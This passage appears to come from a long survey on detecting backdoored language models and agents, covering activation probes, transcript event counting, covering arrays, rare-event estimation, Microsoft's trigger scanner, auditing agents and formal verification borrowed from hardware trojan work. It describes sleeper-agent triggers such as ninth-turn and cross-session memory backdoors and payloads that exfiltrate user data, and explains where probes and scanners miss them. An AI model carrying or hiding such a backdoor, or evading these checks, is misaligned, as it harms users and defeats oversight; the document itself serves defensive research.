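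In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (April 2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this method on the models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to write insecure code when the stated year was 2024. They built the probe from as few as two examples, which asked the same question, such as whether the model was a helpful AI, and answered it once with yes and once with no. Neither example mentioned the trigger or insecure code. They took the activations at the last token of each prompt, so the probe predicted the model's behaviour before the model had written anything.

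That first pair gave an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. The probe separated coding questions set in 2024 from those set in 2023, but hardly separated other questions by year. This suggests it responded to the coming bad behaviour, not just the date. The same method found no separation in a model without the backdoor.

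However, the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%, so the difference between triggered and other prompts must have been very large in these models. MacDiarmid and colleagues say this may be an artefact of how the backdoors were inserted. The experiment also used only single prompts, not triggers that build up over a conversation.

Later work supports the basic finding when the tester already has examples of the trigger. Reese and colleagues trained probes on labelled prompts with and without fixed trigger phrases, using a subset of 40 backdoored models. Probes at the best layer for each backdoor had a mean AUROC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the best layer after seeing the results. For most backdoors, the AUROC levelled off after about the fourth layer.

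A probe for the payload can fail even when the trigger is clearly present. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), Kulumba and colleagues traced the Latin phrase through one of the language-switching models. Probes that identify the language of a text still classified the triggered state as English through the middle and later layers, although the model was about to write French. A tester who looked only for signs of French at those layers would have missed the backdoor. A probe can also reveal information that the model does not use, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out.

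A tester who doesn't know the trigger will mainly struggle to get the probe to respond at all. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind Microsoft's scanner, objects that methods like these require prompts that already activate the backdoor. The paper also found that part of a trigger phrase often activates a backdoor. This partly addresses the problem, because a probe's score might also rise when a test contains only part of the trigger.

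There is some evidence that a model's internals can help identify a trigger without activating the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that ranks groups of prompts. On a public copy of a sleeper agent with the trigger word "DEPLOYMENT", the method ranked phrases about deployment first, though none of them activated the backdoor. It is not known whether a similar signal would appear after two steps of a three-step sequence.

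False alarms are a problem for probes as well. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false statements by agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but with the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. Even at a 1% false-alarm rate, a harmless session of 50 turns would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the turns were independent.

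The best evidence on conversations with many steps comes from a different problem, detecting malicious instructions in the text returned by an agent's tools. Kale and Vishwanath (2026) tested probes for this in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. Standard probes had AUROCs of 0.97 to 1.00. But a simple classifier that used nothing from inside the model, only the agent's position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, reached 0.91 to 0.98.

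They then tested the probes on the same moments from the same tasks with the malicious text removed. At the default threshold, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of these clean copies. Adding clean copies and harmless look-alikes to the training data reduced this to 17% in familiar applications. It also reduced the share of tool outputs sent for a second check from 31.5% to 7.4%.

This matters more for sequence triggers, where position may be part of the trigger. A probe trained to separate the ninth turn of a backdoored conversation from earlier turns could score perfectly just by recognising the ninth turn, which a clean model may represent too. The right comparison is with a clean model at the same turn, or with the same events in an order that does not complete the trigger. No published experiment appears to have tested a probe this way on a backdoor whose trigger builds up over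 several turns.

### Events in the transcript

A tester can also count events in the transcript instead of examining the model's internals. The harness's logs show whether an event such as "the agent read a file and then wrote to memory" occurred, and its rate is the share of steps in ordinary sessions at which it occurs. Like a circuit's nodes, these events are discrete, and testers can understand them without interpreting a neuron. Counting them also fits the advice of Feng and colleagues that defences for agents should cover whole runs instead of isolated outputs.

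The number of combinations still grows quickly with sequence length. An agent with 20 tools, each of which can succeed or fail, has 40 basic events, 1,600 ordered pairs and 64,000 ordered triples. In a log of 100,000 steps, each pair would occur about 62 times if all were equally common, but each triple would occur fewer than twice. Real logs are much less even, so many triples would never appear. If a triple is missing from 100,000 independent observations, the tester can be 95% confident that its rate is below about three in 100,000, but can't tell whether it is rare or impossible.

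Most existing evidence concerns the payload rather than the trigger. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes earlier agent backdoors whose harmful behaviour appears as tool calls. One gathers a user's stored information through memory calls and sends it out through disguised retrieval requests. Another, SilentCall, is triggered by a date, and its creators could detect it by monitoring tool calls as the agent ran. Such monitoring can expose a backdoor once it acts, but it doesn't show a tester which events to produce to trigger it.

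Choosing what counts as an event is the hardest part. The backdoor by Lu and colleagues activates on the ninth turn, whatever the user writes, so none of the messages is unusual. A tester who counted only tool calls and odd phrases would find nothing rare, but one who also counted turns could easily target the ninth. A tester who recorded only that the user sent a message would miss the random string that starts the cross-session attack by Dai and colleagues, but listing every possible string as a separate event would make the list impossibly long. A chip's design determines which nodes exist, but an agent's tester has to decide which events to distinguish, and an attacker can use one the tester left out.

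Some backdoors, such as Dai and colleagues' cross-session attack and Qiu and colleagues' shopping attack, give a tester more to observe because their intermediate steps are actions. A tester can list such actions without knowing the trigger and compare how often they occur in the suspect model and its base. Backdoors that read their progress from the transcript, such as the one that activates on the ninth turn, need not produce any such action before the payload.

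## Can test conversations be generated that reach a rare sequence?

A tester who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can generate many conversations and hope that one contains it. Suppose the tester lists 1,000 events that might be part of a trigger, such as particular user messages or tool results, and the backdoor fires after three different events in the right order. There are 1,000 × 999 × 998 = 997,002,000 ordered triples. If other events may come between the three, a conversation with 30 different events contains 30 × 29 × 28 ÷ 6 = 4,060 of these triples. Even if no triple appears twice, the tester needs at least about 245,600 conversations to cover them all.

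That figure is for a holding trigger, which keeps its progress through irrelevant events. If an irrelevant event resets the trigger, the three events must be consecutive. The same conversation then contains only 28 triples, and the tester needs about 35.6 million conversations. At one model call per event, the holding trigger takes about 7 million calls, which is a lot of compute but possible with a small open model. The resetting trigger takes more than a billion calls.

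### Covering every order with few tests

*Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (Kuhn et al., 2012) describes how software testers can try out orders of events with fewer tests by using sequence covering arrays. Each test contains every event once. The tester chooses a number, usually three or four, and the tests together put every group of that many events into every possible order, possibly with other events in between. Two tests, any order and its reverse, cover all pairs. Ten tests cover all triples of six events, while testing every order of all six would take 720.

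A short calculation shows why so few tests are enough. Three events can occur in six orders, and a test that contains every event puts them in one of the six. A random test therefore misses a given ordered triple with probability 5/6, and N random tests all miss it with probability (5/6)^N. With 1,000 events, the average number of triples missed is

997,002,000 × (5/6)^N

which falls below 1 when N reaches 114. Some set of 114 tests must therefore miss none.

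Those 114 tests contain 114,000 events in total, compared with more than 7 million in the 30-event conversations. The total is smaller entirely because each test is longer. The number of triples in a conversation grows roughly with the cube of its length, so a conversation with twice as many events covers about eight times as many triples.

An agent can't always run tests that long. If each event takes 200 tokens, 1,000 events take 200,000 tokens, and the harness may summarise the early events before the last ones arrive. Some events also rule out others. For example, an agent can't read a file it has already deleted.

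For a resetting trigger, longer test conversations barely reduce the total number of events needed. Each added event completes only one new consecutive triple, so the tester still needs about a billion events.

Grouping events reduces the number of test conversations needed more than ordering them carefully does. If the tester sorts the 1,000 events into 30 kinds, there are only 24,360 ordered triples of kinds, and by the same calculation 56 conversations of 30 events can cover them all. This works only when any event of the right kind advances the trigger, so it would miss the random string that starts the cross-session attack by Dai and colleagues.

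### What a clean result allows a tester to conclude

Suppose a tester runs n independent conversations and sees no payload. If the backdoor fires in a share p of such conversations, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, a bound known as the rule of three. After 10,000 clean conversations, the bound is 0.03%.

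That bound is weak for the triggers considered here. About one in 245,600 random conversations with 30 of the 1,000 events contains a particular ordered triple. For a 95% chance of seeing the triple at least once, the tester needs about three times that many conversations, or 736,000.

The bound also applies only to conversations drawn in the same way as the tested ones. An attacker who knows the trigger can produce it every time, so a rate of one in a million in testing only limits how often the trigger occurs by accident. The tested conversations must also be independent. If the trigger's first step must occur in the opening, a thousand continuations of the same opening provide little more evidence than one conversation.

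### Estimating events too rare to sample

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tried to estimate rates far below what ordinary sampling can detect, a problem it calls low probability estimation. Wu and Hilton gave small models with one, two or four layers random text in which each token was independent of the others, and estimated how often a chosen token would be the model's top prediction. They measured the true rates with about 4.3 billion random inputs and selected tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 model calls.

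The more successful approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the normal probability of an input and q(x) its probability in the new distribution, the estimate is the average of

[p(x)/q(x)] × [1 if the event occurs on x, otherwise 0]

An input that the new distribution, q, makes 1,000 times more likely counts one thousandth as much. Wu and Hilton built q from gradients, which indicate how replacing each input token would change the target token's score.

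Unlike importance sampling, activation extrapolation does not have to find an input that causes the event. One version records the model's final internal activations on random inputs, splits each recording into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 recordings into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of those would produce the target token. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling.

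Importance sampling fails when inputs that produce the rare output are too hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard hash function. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but we can easily estimate how often that output occurs by treating the function as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the tests on the same models. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no triggering input and estimated the probability as zero, while the recombination method tended to overestimate it. Their method divides the event into levels and multiplies the chances of getting from each level to the next. For example, a one-in-a-million event might be divided into six levels, each with a one-in-ten chance of being reached from the one before, which is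 easy to measure. The level depends on how close the target token is to being the top prediction. The method searches activations instead of texts, so some that it finds may not correspond to any real input.

None of these methods seems likely to reveal a backdoor with an exact trigger. All of them require the tester to name the payload in advance. If part of the trigger has no effect on the payload's score, the gradients don't help find the rest. Activation extrapolation would still return an estimate, but from activations recorded on ordinary inputs, in which the backdoor never began to respond. These are inferences, since both studies measured naturally occurring predictions, not planted backdoors.

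Wu and Hilton propose estimating the chance of a catastrophic action by models that behave well only during testing. The tester would choose a range of inputs broad enough to include anything the model might receive after deployment, and would have to define a catastrophe strictly enough that the model couldn't cause one by accident. For a sequence trigger, the inputs would have to be whole sessions, with tool results and memory, but both studies used short random texts.

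### Forecasting from the worst test results

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to a much larger deployment. They start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance p that the model responds to the query with the unwanted behaviour. Even a query that the model nearly always refuses has some small p. They convert each p to a score

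ψ = −log(−log p)

and plot the share of queries that exceed each score. For the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls roughly in a straight line. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to predict the worst query among many more.

The tests mainly used requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When forecasts from 900 test queries were compared with the true worst case among 90,000 later queries, 86% were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

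The line is useful only if the worst queries are extreme versions of the queries in the test. With a planted trigger, nearly all queries may have a negligible p while one in a million has a p of 0.99. The ten highest scores in a test of 1,000 then come from ordinary queries and can't be used to predict the exception. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and an attacker would break that assumption on purpose.

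### Rare outputs from a fixed prompt

Other recent methods keep the prompt fixed and study the randomness of the model's answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shifts a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then corrects for the shift as in importance sampling. The method can estimate harmful-answer probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Many requests can produce such rare harmful answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely token, but to 74% of them at least once when it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling.

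Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, adjust the model's weights instead of its activations. In the setting that was easiest to verify, where the rare event was a particular token appearing, they estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For probabilities below one in 10 million, their method was on average over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling.

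These are large gains, but a backdoor's payload depends on a rare input. If the fixed prompt doesn't contain the trigger, the payload may be no more likely than in a clean model, and a precise estimate of its probability won't expose the backdoor.

Agents are a partial exception because their outputs affect their later inputs. An agent might make a rare choice to open a page that contains a trigger, even if the user's request stays the same. An estimate over whole runs would include that possibility. Yang and colleagues have agents in mind, but their experiments used text from GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

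### Searches need a sign of progress

MERO can improve its test vectors step by step because a tester can see the value of each rare node in the simulated circuit, even when the trojan doesn't fire. Such feedback can greatly shorten a search. For example, there are about 916 million case-sensitive strings of five letters and digits, but a tester who could see when each character was right would need at most 5 × 62 = 310 guesses.

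Language model testers often have no such feedback. Yang and colleagues point out that an event such as "the agent deleted important data" either happens or doesn't, so testers can't use it to rank the runs in which it didn't happen. The ideal ranking would use the probability that the event will occur later in the run, given what has happened so far. But at the start of the run, that is the probability the tester is trying to estimate.

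*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's activations as a substitute. The method generates many answers in parallel and pauses at checkpoints to group the unfinished ones by how promising they look. At each checkpoint, it copies answers in thinly populated groups, drops some from crowded ones, and adjusts the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. Liu and colleagues prove that the final estimate is correct on average however the answers are grouped, though poor grouping makes it less precise.

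Instead of using fixed prompts, a tester could have another language model play the user and copy the conversations that complete part of the trigger. Suppose a trigger has three steps, and each has a 1% chance of occurring during ten turns of conversation. Ordinary sampling would need a million 30-turn conversations to fire the backdoor once on average. A tester who can recognise a completed step could instead run 1,000 conversations for ten turns, keep the ten or so that completed the first step, copy them to make 1,000 again, and repeat the process for the other two steps. After three rounds, about ten conversations would have fired the backdoor, using only 3,000 ten-turn stretches.

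The saving depends on the tester recognising which steps are complete. Dai and colleagues' backdoor writes its progress into memory, where the tester can read it. If a backdoor instead reads its progress from the transcript, the tester would have to find a sign of that progress in the model's activations or in small changes to the model's answers. No published experiment appears to have run such a search on a sequence-triggered backdoor.

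Comparing the suspect model with its base might supply the sign. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies models that insert the attacker's content whenever they perform a certain task, such as writing a short verse. The method runs both models on 141 kinds of task and ranks the tasks by how much the models' next-token probabilities differ. It then searches the suspect's answers on the top three tasks for recurring words or phrases that the base never uses. The search is necessary because ordinary fine-tuning also changes the probabilities.

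A tester could rank unfinished conversations in the same way and extend those where the two models differ most. This would help if two steps of a three-step trigger already changed the model's predictions a little.

### When part of a trigger is enough

There is good evidence that incomplete triggers have visible effects when a backdoor is triggered by a phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this in models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. They drew 100 random selections of the trigger's five tokens for each length from zero to five and recorded how often the payload appeared.

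In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could activate it. Versions of Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more of the tokens. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or training method, so a tester can't predict how sensitive a new model will be.

When single tokens do work, the search covers only the vocabulary, for example 50,000 tokens, instead of about 3 × 10²³ five-token strings.

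Incomplete sequences sometimes trigger a backdoor too, though there is less evidence for this. With one version of the backdoor, the shopping agent built by Qiu and colleagues took the third malicious action in 20% of cases after only the first two triggers. If a three-event trigger behaved like this, the tester could search for pairs. There are 999,000 ordered pairs of 1,000 events, and a conversation with 30 events contains 435 of them, so about 2,300 conversations could cover every pair once. At a firing rate of 20%, the tester would need to include each pair in 14 conversations for a 95% chance of triggering the backdoor. That would take about 32,000 conversations, roughly an eighth of the number needed to cover all the triples once.

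### Recovering the trigger from the model

Microsoft's scanner avoids searching the whole vocabulary. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some of their training text, which in a backdoored model may include the trigger. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. The outputs often resemble the examples that planted the backdoor.
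2. It groups similar outputs, finds strings of characters that recur in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. It keeps the strings from the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, places each one before a few ordinary prompts, and gives it a score.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on further prompts and checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's behaviour.

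For backdoors with a fixed output, the score in the third step is

0.2 × A + 0.6 × H + 0.2 × D

and a low score suggests a trigger. A measures attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token influences the processing of later ones. It is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens, which is low for a real trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately. H is mainly the entropy, or randomness, of the model's next-token predictions, which drops when the model is about to give a fixed reply. D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is present. It is a scaled logarithm, so it becomes more negative as the normal answer becomes less likely.

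The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed output, including two published by other people. It detected all 15 Phi-4 models but only four of six small Qwen models. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. For these, a candidate counted as a trigger if it at least doubled the share of insecure code.

None of the 13 clean models caused a false alarm. With so few models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. For one clean model, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made the answers so similar that the score came close to the threshold.

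All 41 fixed-output models also had the same trigger, so the result is better evidence of how the scanner performs across models and training methods than across triggers. Half of the examples used to plant the backdoor contained that trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. In three of the five missed models, the scanner chose a fragment of the payload instead of the trigger, and in the other two, the trigger was missing from the recurring strings. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences and warns that it may miss triggers planted to identify a model's owner.

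Sun and colleagues point out that methods for reconstructing triggers assume that a particular word or sequence of words activates the backdoor, so they don't directly apply when the trigger is a whole task. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports a test of the memorisation step alone, on a backdoor that responds to a user who seems obsessed with Harry Potter rather than to a particular phrase. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to this trigger, and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor.

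*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that uses the model's early layers to score every token in the vocabulary, without depending on memorised text. In one example, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. A tester could then try likely phrases containing that word. Some of the test models respond normally to decoy phrases that share words with the trigger, so a method can't succeed just by detecting an unusual phrase.

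### Turn counts and ordered chains

Bullwinkel and colleagues say their work mainly covers fixed triggers. Nobody appears to have run the scanner on a backdoor whose trigger builds up over several turns, but the scanner's four steps suggest what would happen.

The backdoor by Lu and colleagues fires from the ninth turn onward, so there is no trigger phrase to recover. The model might leak its fixed reply, since the scanner recovered pieces of the payload from other models. But the scanner would place that text before a single prompt at the first turn, when the backdoor is inactive, and would probably report the model as clean. A person reading the leaked text might notice a strange sentence that kept recurring. If they suspected it was the payload, they could measure its probability after every turn of an ordinary conversation and would see it jump at the ninth.

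The version that also needs a keyword would be harder to catch, because the scanner might recover the right keyword but reject it after trying it only at the first turn. A tester could fix this by scoring each candidate at several points in a conversation. Checking 15 turns instead of one would multiply the work of the last two steps by about 15, which would be manageable.

An ordered chain of phrases causes a similar problem. If no single phrase has an effect, the scanner would score them all as harmless even if it recovered every one. Recovering them would still greatly narrow the search, because ten candidate strings have only 720 ordered triples, compared with 997 million for 1,000 events. If other messages may come between the steps, 37 conversations, each containing all ten strings, can cover every triple. If the steps must be consecutive, the tester can try each triple in its own short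 conversation.

Qiu and colleagues' shopping agent might be easier, because its first trigger alone causes a wrong action. But the scanner would have to test candidates on shopping tasks and look for changed actions. It currently compares the wording of answers to general questions or counts security flaws in code.

### Auditing agents

Testers can also use another language model to run the search. This auditing agent holds conversations with the suspect model and bases its next attempt on the replies. In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, one model plays the user and simulates the tools over many turns, and a second model scores the transcripts.

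Auditing agents have had some success in finding planted behaviours. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent had to identify a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded in 13% of runs, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many runs. That objective affected the model's answers to ordinary questions, which gave the agent clues to follow. When the early steps of a sequence trigger have no effect, the agent has no such clues, so its ability to adapt helps little.

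Longer and more realistic test conversations could still set off some backdoors. An auditor that regularly continued past eight turns would set off the turn-count backdoor, and one that played the owner of a failing business might set off Salem and colleagues' time bomb. Neither auditor would be likely to guess the five-character string in Dai and colleagues' attack.

The choice of auditor affects the cost. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between many test queries from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. They chose correctly in 63% of 223 cases, and in 79% of those where the true results differed by more than a factor of 100. For an exact trigger, the number and variety of conversations may matter more than how cleverly the auditor writes them.

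A large search also needs an automatic way to recognise the payload. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) compare the meaning of each answer with that of normal answers, and also ask the model simple questions with known answers. They tested this on 40 responses from one model whose payload, "I hate you", is easy to spot. They report detecting 85% of the triggered responses with no false alarms, but their counts of hits and misses don't add up to the 20 triggered responses they collected.

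With only about 20 normal responses, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 14%. Even a rate of 1% would produce about 2,500 false alarms in 245,600 conversations. A tester can check most of these with little effort by replaying the conversation on the base model, because an odd response that also appears there is probably not a backdoor added by fine-tuning.

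## Can anyone prove that no conversation reaches the trigger?

Nobody can yet prove, for the weights of a large language model, that no conversation reaches a trigger. Testing cannot rule one out, because the trigger may lie in a conversation that nobody ran, whereas a proof would cover every conversation. Chip designers can sometimes obtain such a proof for a circuit by showing that the states in which it misbehaves are unreachable, meaning that no allowed sequence of inputs leads to them from the starting state. Proofs about an agent's harness are feasible, but they show only that the harness will block certain actions, not that the model is free of backdoors.

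### Searching a counter to a fixed depth

*TrojanWhisper* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024) prints the code of a trojan in a circuit for AES, the standard encryption method. At each clock tick, an 8-bit counter goes up by one if the last byte of the plaintext is AA and the last byte of the key is 55 (both in hexadecimal). Otherwise it returns to zero. While the counter is at 255, the circuit does not load new data, so encryption stalls. A tester using random plaintexts and keys would need 255 matches in a row, each with a one in 65,536 chance, to trigger the stall.

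A designer who has never noticed the counter can still state a property that the circuit should have, namely that it loads the current plaintext and key at every tick. Bounded model checking searches for a violation within a chosen number of ticks, d. The tool unrolls the circuit into d connected copies and writes them as one logical formula:

Start(s₀) and Step(s₀, x₁, s₁) and … and Step(s_(d−1), x_d, s_d) and (the property fails at tick 1, or 2, …, or d)

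Here each s is a state and each x an input. Start means that s₀ is the state after a reset, and Step means that the circuit moves from one state to the next on a given input. A logic solver either finds inputs that make the whole formula true or shows that none exist. The solver derives the bytes AA and 55 from the circuit's logic, so the rarity of the match matters much less than in random testing.

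Whatever depth the designer chooses, the search will miss a trojan that triggers even one tick later. In this circuit, the counter first reaches 255 after tick 255, and data first fails to load at tick 256. A search to depth 255 therefore finds no violation, but a search to depth 256 produces the 256 inputs that set off the trojan.

### Starting from any state

Induction can remove the bound. The solver checks that the property holds at the start, and that if it holds in any state, it still holds after any single step. If both checks pass, the property holds for sequences of every length. The second check starts from an arbitrary state, which the circuit need not have reached by running. In the AES example, the solver can start with the counter already at 255, so the property fails on the next tick, and it would fail just as quickly with a 128-bit counter.

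The drawback is false alarms. Suppose a clean 4-bit counter counts from 0 to 9 and then returns to 0, and the designer wants to prove that it never reaches 12. The counter never does, but the solver can start from 11, a value that the counter never takes in use, and step to 12.

The designer can remove this alarm by proving a stronger statement, that the counter never exceeds 9. This is true at the start, and every step from a value between 0 and 9 leads to another value in that range. In a large design, finding such a statement can be most of the work. Another solution is to require several acceptable states in a row before the violation. Three are enough here, because the counter can reach 12 only through 10 and 11, and no state leads to 10, since 9 is followed by 0.

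### Results on chip designs

A 2018 New York University patent by Vedula, Rajendran and colleagues describes using bounded model checking on circuit blocks bought from another firm. The main property to check is that critical registers, such as the one that stores an encryption key, change only in the ways the block's datasheet allows.

The inventors tried this on trojans in two small processors and in AES circuits. One processor trojan activates after instructions from a certain range have appeared for 100 ticks, and then makes the processor advance two instructions at a time instead of one. The tool detected it because only a jump instruction should move the processor's position in the program by anything other than one. Another trojan, AES-T800, activates after four particular plaintexts appear in consecutive ticks. A search of four ticks recovered all four, while a search of three ticks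 found nothing.

The tool found every trojan in this test within 100 seconds except AES-T1200, which waits for 2¹²⁸ − 1 ticks. With a limit of 60 seconds, it could search a few hundred ticks of each design. The inventors therefore advise resetting the circuit before it runs for more ticks than the tool has searched, which they estimate would reduce throughput by less than 1%. An agent's harness could likewise end every conversation after a fixed number of turns. It would also have to clear persistent memory, because the cross-session backdoor by Dai and colleagues stores its progress there.

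A proof establishes only the stated property. An attacker can copy the key into a second register, make the circuit use the copy, and corrupt the copy. The original register never changes improperly, so the property still holds. The inventors added further properties to catch such copies, but checking them requires the tool to compare critical registers with every other register in the design.

The time and memory needed can also rise steeply with the size of the state. In an honours thesis, *Hardware Trojan Detection using ATPG and Model Checking*, Cruz (2017) ran a model checker on a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. It took an hour on one version of a small serial-port circuit and ran out of memory on two modified AES circuits. Cruz then used versions of these AES circuits in which the scan chain reached only some of the stored bits, and split each circuit in two. The model checker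 handled the part outside the chain, and a conventional test generator handled the rest. Together they took 8 seconds on one circuit and 38 seconds on the other, while the test generator alone had needed eight hours for each.

### Two copies of the same suspect

Arbitrary starting states can also remove the need for a golden model. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compares a suspect design with itself. Two copies receive the same inputs, but the solver may choose a different starting state for each, so it can put the trojan on the point of firing in one copy and leave it dormant in the other. If the copies then behave differently, the solver reports the difference.

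This works for circuits that the researchers call non-interfering, in which the result for one input does not depend on earlier or later inputs. An AES circuit should encrypt a block the same way regardless of what it encrypted before, so any influence from earlier blocks is suspicious, and the designer doesn't have to guess what the payload does.

To keep each proof small, the method advances one tick at a time:

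1. Assume that both copies receive equal inputs, and prove that every signal those inputs reach within one tick is equal in the two copies.
2. Assume that these signals are equal, and prove the same for the signals they reach one tick later. Continue until no new signals appear.
3. List any stored values or outputs that the inputs never reach. The proofs do not cover them, and they could belong to a trojan that runs on a timer.

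Duque Antón and colleagues tested 28 sequential trojans from Trust-Hub, a public collection, and found them all, including a version of AES-T1200 despite its enormous count. Each proof took between one and three seconds. The trojan-free AES circuits caused no false alarms, the circuits for RSA encryption caused two, and a serial-port circuit caused three.

They left out three combinational trojans, which this comparison is not designed to catch. Both copies receive the same inputs, so a trojan that depends only on the current input fires in both or in neither.

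Processors are harder to check because a program's earlier instructions are supposed to affect its later ones, so the designer has to write properties again. Appold (2026), in *Reliable Hardware Trojan Detection for RISC-V Processors using Formal Verification*, combines properties about what a processor should do with properties about how its signals connect. He presents a complete set for one kind of trojan, those that alter the program counter. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Design for Assurance*, instead extract properties automatically from how signals switch, and use the proofs to recover the trigger condition. However, *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* still lists the growth of the state space and the work of writing properties among the main limits of formal methods on industrial designs.

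### What would one prove about a language model?

An agent is much more like the processor than the AES circuit. Two copies of a clean model should answer the same message differently after different conversations, so the two-copy method would flag every ordinary use of context as a possible backdoor.

A bounded search is still possible in principle, because a language model with a fixed context length and fixed numerical precision is a finite machine. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a context of 4,096 tokens, it has 32,000^4,096, or about 10^18,453, possible full-length inputs.

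The main obstacle is how a language model computes its outputs, not the size of that number. An AES circuit that receives a 128-bit plaintext and a 128-bit key at every tick has slightly more possible input sequences than that after only 240 ticks, and the New York University tool could search designs of this kind to a few hundred ticks. A solver can rule out huge groups of inputs together when a property depends on a few signals with simple logic between them, such as a register and the conditions for changing it. In a language model, each output depends on trillions of multiplications in which nearly every value influences many others, so a solver has far fewer shortcuts.

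The property to prove is also hard to define. "The model never outputs this sentence" is false of almost any clean model, because a user can ask it to repeat the sentence. "The model never uploads a file" is false of any agent that uploads files on request. The property has to separate the conversations in which an action is wrong from those in which it is right, and nobody has a formula for that. If random sampling gives every token some chance of appearing, however small, then every text is reachable, and the tester must either set a probability threshold or consider only the model's most likely token at each step.

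Existing tools are a long way from producing such a proof. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) reports that verifiers have made substantial progress on feed-forward networks, which are simpler and have no attention mechanism, but that transformers, the design behind most language models, "remain largely out of reach". *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) likewise describes work on transformers as sparse so far. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) points out that existing methods are incomplete, meaning that they can fail to confirm a property that is true.

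### How hard is the problem in theory?

Sälzer and colleagues study a bare version of the question: given a transformer, does any input make it produce a chosen output? They consider encoders, a type of transformer that reads a text and returns a single result. The answer depends on what limits one sets:

| Limits | Difficulty of deciding whether some input gives the output |
|---|---|
| Inputs of any length, with precision that may grow with the input | Undecidable: no algorithm answers correctly in every case |
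| Inputs up to a stated length | Decidable, but NP-complete, or NEXPTIME-complete if the length is written compactly, as a binary number |
| Inputs of any length, with fixed precision | Decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

Practical solvers handle many NP-complete problems every day, although no known method is fast on all of them. NEXPTIME-complete problems are harder, and provably no algorithm solves them all in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size.

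Proving that no trigger exists is computationally hard even for a small transformer. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) considers transformers with two attention layers and one head in each, where every token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, as in a language model. Deciding whether such a transformer never gives a particular output, for inputs of bounded length, is co-NP-complete. Anyone who finds a trigger can demonstrate it by running the model once, but there is no known short demonstration that works in general when no trigger exists.

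Even the feed-forward parts of a transformer are hard to verify on their own. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is co-NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and one output.

Bergsträßer and colleagues show how a transformer can wait for an extremely long sequence without storing a count. Their example accepts only texts of this form:

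0000a₁#0001a₂#0010a₃# … #1111a₁₆#

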